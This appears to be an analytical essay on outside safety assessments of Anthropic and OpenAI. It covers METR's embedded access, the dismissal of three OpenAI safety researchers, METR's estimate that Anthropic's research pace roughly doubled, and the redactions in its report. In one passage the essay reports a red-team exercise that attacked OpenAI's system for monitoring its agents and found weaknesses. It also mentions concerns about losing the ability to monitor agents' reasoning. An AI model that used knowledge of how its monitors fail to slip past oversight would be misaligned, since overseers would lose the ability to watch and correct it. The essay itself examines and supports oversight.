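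OpenAI has responded to doubts about its programme in general terms, saying it remains committed to outside evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a more complete assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. A short pilot is a reasonable way to begin because each side needs to learn how to protect secrets, but it would be a poor substitute for what Altman promised if the larger assessment never happened.

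#### Who chooses and who pays

Experts quoted by CNA worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the reviewers' daily work better than their authority, because a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors, and the regulator that employs them can punish the bank.

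Payment is less of a problem. METR is funded by donations and says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a page on its website, that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It isn't short of money either, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months.

An assessor that takes no money from developers can still be influenced by its need for access. METR can't do this work unless developers let it in, so it has a reason not to upset them. Its record so far is reassuring. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample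 and how the questions were asked. Anthropic gave METR deeper access three months later. Donors could pull METR in the opposite direction, since they fund it partly to track the risk of self-improving AI and may give more when METR finds that risk.

Developers have sound reasons for some of the limits they place on outside assessors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a small nonprofit that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and stolen secrets could help a careless competitor catch up.

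### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. At OpenAI, three employees lost their jobs around the start of October in a dispute that involved communication with outside assessors.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety or alignment, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed OpenAI really dismissed him because he had spent months warning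 that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied it. Wang warned that other employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

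OpenAI rejects this account. It told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). It said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns, and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

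The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. All three researchers had publicly criticised OpenAI or warned about AI shortly before they were dismissed. Dismissing three safety researchers at once, including the contact for an outside investigation, was bound to look like retaliation. But a company that had found a real leak might also say little about it, to protect the secret and because personnel matters are usually private. OpenAI could let its Safety and Security Committee or an outside lawyer examine the evidence and publish a verdict without revealing what the three had shared.

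Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but that doesn't seem to have happened. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR is also one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilots.

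The damage to assessors may be harder to see. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so many will say less. A list of pre-approved contacts could help by clarifying who may talk, but it also lets OpenAI decide whom assessors hear from. METR's proposed private interviews would be better protection if assessors could choose whom to interview.

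### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

METR published its most important findings from inside a developer on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress down. The answers matter because faster progress leaves less time to test each model before it helps build the next.

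This work was separate from the embedded team's. Anthropic had arranged it earlier in the year, on terms that gave the company much broader rights to remove material. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied test scores, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best collected data for them and commented on their analysis. This probably improved the work, but it also gave the company some influence over it.

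#### From test scores to "twice as fast"

The part of the evidence that outsiders can see best is a single index of models' scores. Different models take different tests, and old tests become too easy, so the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models climbed this scale before and after October 2025:

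acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimates that models gained points 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that a reader who saw only the public models could have explained their progress as one sudden jump with no change in pace afterwards.

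The result depends on some choices, as these estimates show.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Index of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading of Anthropic's scores | 1.4 |

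METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less specialised for such tests than its competitors' models.

Ord, a philosopher, objected that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which would normally produce a single jump. Excluding that jump, he found a pace of 1.4. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this a fair point about the scores, but relays a reply from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. Shlegeris may well be right, but his reply relies on evidence that Ord can't examine.

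METR also asked Anthropic's staff about their productivity. In informal polls, those who used the company's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is six times METR's estimate for overall progress. People may misjudge their own speed, or they may do some tasks much faster and then wait for experiments to finish. METR found such reports hard to interpret but thought them consistent with a doubling of overall progress.

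#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority of it, perhaps 80%, and called this very uncertain. If the pace is twice what it was, the simplest way to split the increase is

extra pace due to AI = 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8

Other causes would then explain the remaining 0.2, so Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists. METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

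METR found no bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that was likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident, because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Anthropic redacted this analysis, so outside specialists can't check it for bottlenecks that METR missed.

All these estimates apply to well-specified tasks, such as a programming problem with a right answer. METR didn't establish that messier work had sped up as much.

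### The August risk report and the threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Rodriguez describes it as the point at which AI lets Anthropic make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that it had not reached this threshold and that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two.

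Anthropic was less sure in the full version of the report, which METR saw. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises how that version differs from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

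"Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but it is misleading because most readers would not guess that Anthropic was 0.03 away from its own threshold and unsure which side it was on. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No outsider could have found the problem with the wording without seeing both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

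#### Did METR cause the declaration?

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR had mostly measured what had already happened, so Anthropic's stated reason doesn't suggest that METR forced the declaration, although the timing does.

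Other evidence also suggests that Anthropic was already moving toward this position on its own. Its estimates had risen from at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. On the day METR published, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat, he also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Anthropic knew METR's conclusions before anyone else because it had to redact the draft of about 100 pages. The five-day gap is therefore weak evidence of when Anthropic decided.

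However, Anthropic's stated reason is also convenient, because pointing to future models let it make the declaration without answering METR's criticism. If it had said that current models met the threshold, people would have asked whether the July models had met it too, and whether the August report had been wrong.

METR also made it riskier for Anthropic to say nothing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said publicly that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors could have sued if its filing left out something an outside assessor had said publicly. METR probably didn't change what Anthropic believed, but it may well have led Anthropic to make the declaration sooner and made another claim of "less than two" very hard to defend. If Anthropic had already drafted the declaration before August, METR made less difference than this, but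 Anthropic hasn't published such a draft.

The declaration changed little at first. According to Rodriguez, who wanted Anthropic to put in place security strong enough to stop the best-resourced hackers, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications. Anthropic announced a training delay on November 30, but its October filing had already mentioned one, so the delay probably wasn't a response to METR or the declaration.

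### Reading a report with missing evidence

METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about.

The argument is plausible, because the best evidence that research has sped up is a description of what sped it up. But a developer could use the same argument to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders, who would see only a blank space in either case, could not tell the difference without the assessor's help.

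#### What a note about redactions adds

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether METR's findings depended on that material. An invented example shows why this right is useful. Suppose assessors carry out 100 reviews and 20 find something worrying. The developers allow 5 of those findings to be published and remove the other 15. They also remove harmless trade secrets from 30 of the other 80 reports. Without such disclosures, readers see 5 worrying reports and 95 that look clean.

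| What readers know about a clean-looking report | Number of reports | With a worrying finding removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors can't mention removals | 95 | 15 | 16% |
| Assessors can, and report none | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Assessors can, and report some | 45 | 15 | 33% |

If assessors can say when material has been removed, readers can trust 50 of the reports and ask questions about the other 45, instead of treating every clean report with the same mild suspicion. Developers also have a reason to redact less, because each removal now makes readers trust them somewhat less. If assessors can add that the missing material affected their conclusions, readers can identify the 15 reports where it did.

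METR went further than a general note and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Transluce has a similar right to say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

#### Trusting the assessor instead

Anthropic removed the evidence behind METR's conclusion but left the conclusion in. Readers can be fairly confident that METR believes what it published, since it shared its main conclusions freely and McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form them. But they can't tell whether other experts would have drawn the same conclusion from the same data. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development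 Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Three things make METR's judgement more believable. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Part of its finding was unwelcome to the company that controlled its access. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also checked some of the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced. These are reasons to take "about twice as fast" seriously, but the 80% attributed to AI is still no more than an informed guess.

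Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that people were too quick to talk about outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" developers. She wrote in a personal capacity, before METR finished its study. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way to check it. Developers don't usually make clear claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Standards can develop only if many people can see the evidence and argue about it, rather than having to rely on one assessor's opaque judgement.

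Her argument also applies to OpenAI's formal attestations. A signed statement that OpenAI ran a particular test before a release could be useful even if the details stayed secret, because the claim is either true or false, and a court or regulator could act on a false one. Attesting that a model is safe would add little, because experts don't agree on how to determine that.

A developer can show the evidence to someone who must keep it secret but has the power to act on it. This is a middle option between publishing everything and asking people to trust the assessor. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members of Congress should ask for METR's full report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have this role when it receives Transluce's complete findings, which it will get without a subpoena.
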